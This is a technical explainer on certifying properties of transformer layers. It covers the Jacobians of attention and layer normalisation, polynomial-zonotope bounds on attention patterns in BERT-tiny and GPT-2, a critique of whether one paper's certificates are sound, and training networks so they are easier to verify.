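Transformers, the architecture behind language models, represent a text as a list of tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own vector, called an embedding. An attention head updates one token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. From the vectors, it computes a query q for the token in question, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ for every token j:

```
scores:   aⱼ = q · kⱼ / √m
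weights:  sⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(aᵢ)
output:   o  = Σⱼ sⱼ vⱼ
```

Here m is the length of the query vector. The second line is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

Writing ′ for the derivative with respect to one input coordinate, the chain rule gives:

```
aⱼ′ = (q′ · kⱼ + q · kⱼ′) / √m
sⱼ′ = sⱼ (aⱼ′ − Σᵢ sᵢ aᵢ′)
o′  = Σⱼ (sⱼ vⱼ′ + sⱼ′ vⱼ)
```

The Jacobian of a ReLU network alternates known weight matrices with unknown activation slopes. In the Jacobian of self-attention, one term multiplies two attention weights, an entry of a query or key, and an entry of a value, all of which depend on the input. Bound propagation needs a separate relaxation for each of these multiplications and for the softmax.

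Attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Consider two tokens with scalar embeddings x₁ and x₂, and let the query, key and value all equal the embedding. At x₁ = 0, both scores for the first token are zero, so both weights are 1/2. The first token's output then changes with x₁ at the rate 1/2 + x₂²/4, which grows without limit as x₂ grows. A certificate for such a network must therefore restrict the inputs to a bounded region.

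### Layer normalisation

Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation after training, it computes both numbers from the current input. If z is the normalised vector of length d, the Jacobian of this step is:

(1/σ) · (I − 11ᵀ/d − zzᵀ/d)

In this formula, 1 is a column of ones. The Jacobian involves dividing by a quantity that varies with the input, and it also contains products of the normalised features. It can be very large even though the output is bounded. For example, if the two features are t and −t and the usual constant of 10⁻⁵ is added to the variance, the first output is t/√(t² + 10⁻⁵), which always lies between −1 and 1 but has a slope of 316 at t = 0.

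Intervals can fail completely here, because if they allow the variance to be close to zero, the division makes the output bounds enormous. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report widths of around 10¹⁵ for BERT-tiny, a language model with two layers and 4.4 million parameters, in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

### Polynomial zonotopes for attention patterns

Zhang, Huang and colleagues certify properties of the attention weights instead of the Jacobian, such as whether a head gives its largest weight to the same token throughout a region. Interpretability researchers often infer what a head does from its attention on individual texts, and a certificate would show that the pattern also holds for nearby inputs.

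The method represents sets as polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows products of the factors. This suits attention scores, which are quadratic in the head's inputs. If α lists the factors, the difference between a rival token's score and the top token's score has the form c + a·α + αᵀHα, with H symmetric. It can be no larger than:

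c + Σᵢ |aᵢ| + Σᵢ max(0, Hᵢᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ |Hᵢⱼ|

If this bound is negative for every rival token, the top token cannot change. Verifying this property doesn't require relaxing the softmax, because the softmax preserves the order of the scores.

Other properties need bounds on the weights themselves, and for these the method uses the fact that the weights sum to 1. Suppose three weights lie in [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.45] and [0, 0.05]. The intervals alone allow the second to exceed the first. But since the second is at most 0.45 and the third at most 0.05, the first must be at least 0.5, so the second can't exceed it.

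The following table gives the percentage of cases in which each method certified the top token when every coordinate of every embedding could shift by up to the stated amount. The last column gives the percentage in which neither random sampling nor a gradient-based attack changed the top token.

| Model and layer | Shift | Zonotopes | CROWN | Intervals | No change found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
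| BERT-tiny, second | 0.002 | 92.5% | 51.2% | 3.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small, third | 0.001 | 27.1% | 4.2% | 21.9% | 62.5% |

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The results for its first two layers come from five texts, and the results for its third layer come from only one. In the later layers of both models, all three methods start from the same enclosure of the earlier layers' output, so the comparison in those layers covers only the attention step.

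CROWN does worse than intervals on GPT-2 because it separately relaxes each of the 64 products of query and key entries that add up to an attention score, while the interval method first combines the query and key weights into a single matrix. If two of the products are xy and −xy, they cancel in the matrix, but their separate relaxations leave an error. The CROWN baseline was also an early version without optimised slopes, so the table does not show what a current verifier could achieve.

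These regions are small. In BERT-tiny, the largest coordinate difference between the two closest token embeddings is 0.030, and the median distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.106, so a shift of 0.002 never turns one word into another. On GPT-2's first layer, a shift of 0.005 already reduces the zonotope rate to 9.6%.

One application of the method concerned two first-layer GPT-2 heads that earlier research had identified as detecting repeated words. With a shift of 0.0005, the method certified the top token on all 60 test sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other. Zhang, Huang and colleagues interpret this as a large difference in robustness. The second head was less reliable even on the unperturbed sentences, attending to the expected word in only 36 of them, but the missing certificates do not prove that the shift changes its top token.

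### Are these certificates sound?

For deeper layers, the method replaces all the earlier layers f with a linear approximation at the original input x₀ and adds a remainder r for the error:

f(x₀ + εα) = f(x₀) + εJ(x₀)α ± r

The remainder has to cover how much the Jacobian changes within the region. Certified bounds on the Jacobian would give such a remainder. If entry j of a row equals Jⱼ at x₀ and lies in [Lⱼ, Uⱼ] throughout the region, then ε Σⱼ max(Uⱼ − Jⱼ, Jⱼ − Lⱼ) is a valid remainder for that row.

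Zhang, Huang and colleagues instead compute the Jacobian at 30 sampled points and take the largest change. They add a correction for variation between the points and, for whole-model predictions, multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 for BERT-tiny and 2 for GPT-2. The largest sampled change can be smaller than the true maximum, and no fixed factor is guaranteed to make up the difference.

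Such a failure occurred in their own tests of GPT-2's next-word check, which uses another sampled estimate, for how far the last hidden vector can move. With a factor of 1.5, an attack broke two of the certificates. Raising the factor to 2 removed both failures but reduced the percentage certified at a shift of 0.002 from 54% to 40%. No attack then succeeded against a certified prediction in 450 tests on the two models. This is good empirical evidence of robustness, but choosing a factor that survives the available attacks does not prove it.

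They defend the method as sound because the remainder also has a proven upper bound, and the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of that bound on a small test network. This comparison cannot establish soundness, because an estimate far below a proven upper bound may still be below the true maximum. Using the proven bound would make the method sound, but the remainder would be at least 75 times larger, so the method could probably certify very little.

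A more serious problem appears in results that do not use this remainder. A successful attack disproves any certificate for the same case, so a sound method cannot certify more cases than survive attack. One property tested on GPT-2's first layer was that attention on a chosen token stays above 0.2. With a shift of 0.005, the method certified this property in 85.4% of 480 cases, but only 44.8% survived attack. If both figures describe the same cases and the same property, at least 195 certificates are false. Zhang, Huang and colleagues write that the attacks disrupt attention where their method certifies it, but they present this as an advantage of the method.

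The top-token results in the table do not have this contradiction. Their first-layer figures are the most credible because they also avoid the sampled remainder. The deeper-layer figures are better read as estimates.

### What current programs accept

A verifier can bound a network's Jacobian only if it has a derivative rule for each operator and a relaxation for every nonlinear operation in that rule. A verifier that can bound an operator's output may therefore still be unable to bound the Jacobian of a network that contains it.

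| Method | Layers | Activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RecurJac | fully connected | slopes bounded and never negative: ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh, arctan |
| Shi and colleagues | fully connected and convolutional | ReLU in the experiments; others if the range of the slope is known |
| alpha,beta-CROWN | graphs of supported operators | those with a gradient node and the relaxations it needs |

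RecurJac requires activations with nonnegative slopes, which excludes GELU, the usual activation in transformers. GELU's slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13. Shi and colleagues' chords still work for such a range [l, u], because the upper limit max(l·g, u·g) is convex in g whatever the signs of l and u.

Li and colleagues note that computation graphs can represent residual networks and transformers, but a particular model may still need changes. To bound BERT-tiny's output with alpha-CROWN, Zhang, Huang and colleagues had to rewrite the softmax and replace GELU with a similar function, which lowered the model's accuracy on their test sentences from 100% to 90%. Bounding its Jacobian would also require relaxations for the derivatives of the softmax and the activation function.

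### Training networks that are easier to certify

A developer can train the network to be easier to verify instead of improving the verifier. One way is to penalise unstable neurons. For a neuron with pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u, the loss could include the smaller of u and −l, which is how far the neuron is from being stable. Bound propagation is differentiable, so ordinary training can reduce this penalty. However, the network becomes less flexible, because if every neuron is stable over a region, the network is affine there and cannot fit any curvature in the data.

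Smaller weights reduce the Jacobian, but the reduction is not always useful. Halving the output weights halves both the slopes and the margins between classes, so the certified robustness radius stays the same. It also leaves the signs of the derivatives unchanged. In Jordan and Dimakis's experiment, a penalty on large weights even raised the Lipschitz constant.

A network can also have a Lipschitz limit by design, for instance by keeping the norm of every layer at or below 1. The limit holds for all inputs without verification, but the design may exclude some functions that satisfy the limit. For example, |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its two layers have ℓ∞ norms of 1 and 2. Scaling the second layer down to a norm of 1 gives 0.5|x|. Activations that sort their inputs avoid this loss because they can compute |x| as the larger of x and −x. Monotone designs have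 a similar trade-off, since nonnegative weights make a ReLU network monotone but also force it to be convex.

How much this reduces accuracy depends on the task and the size of the region. When Wicker and colleagues trained for narrow gradient bounds, accuracy fell by a few percent on medical images, and the drop on digits grew with the perturbation size. Shi and colleagues did not use their tighter linear bounds for training, and describe bringing verification and training closer together as an open challenge.
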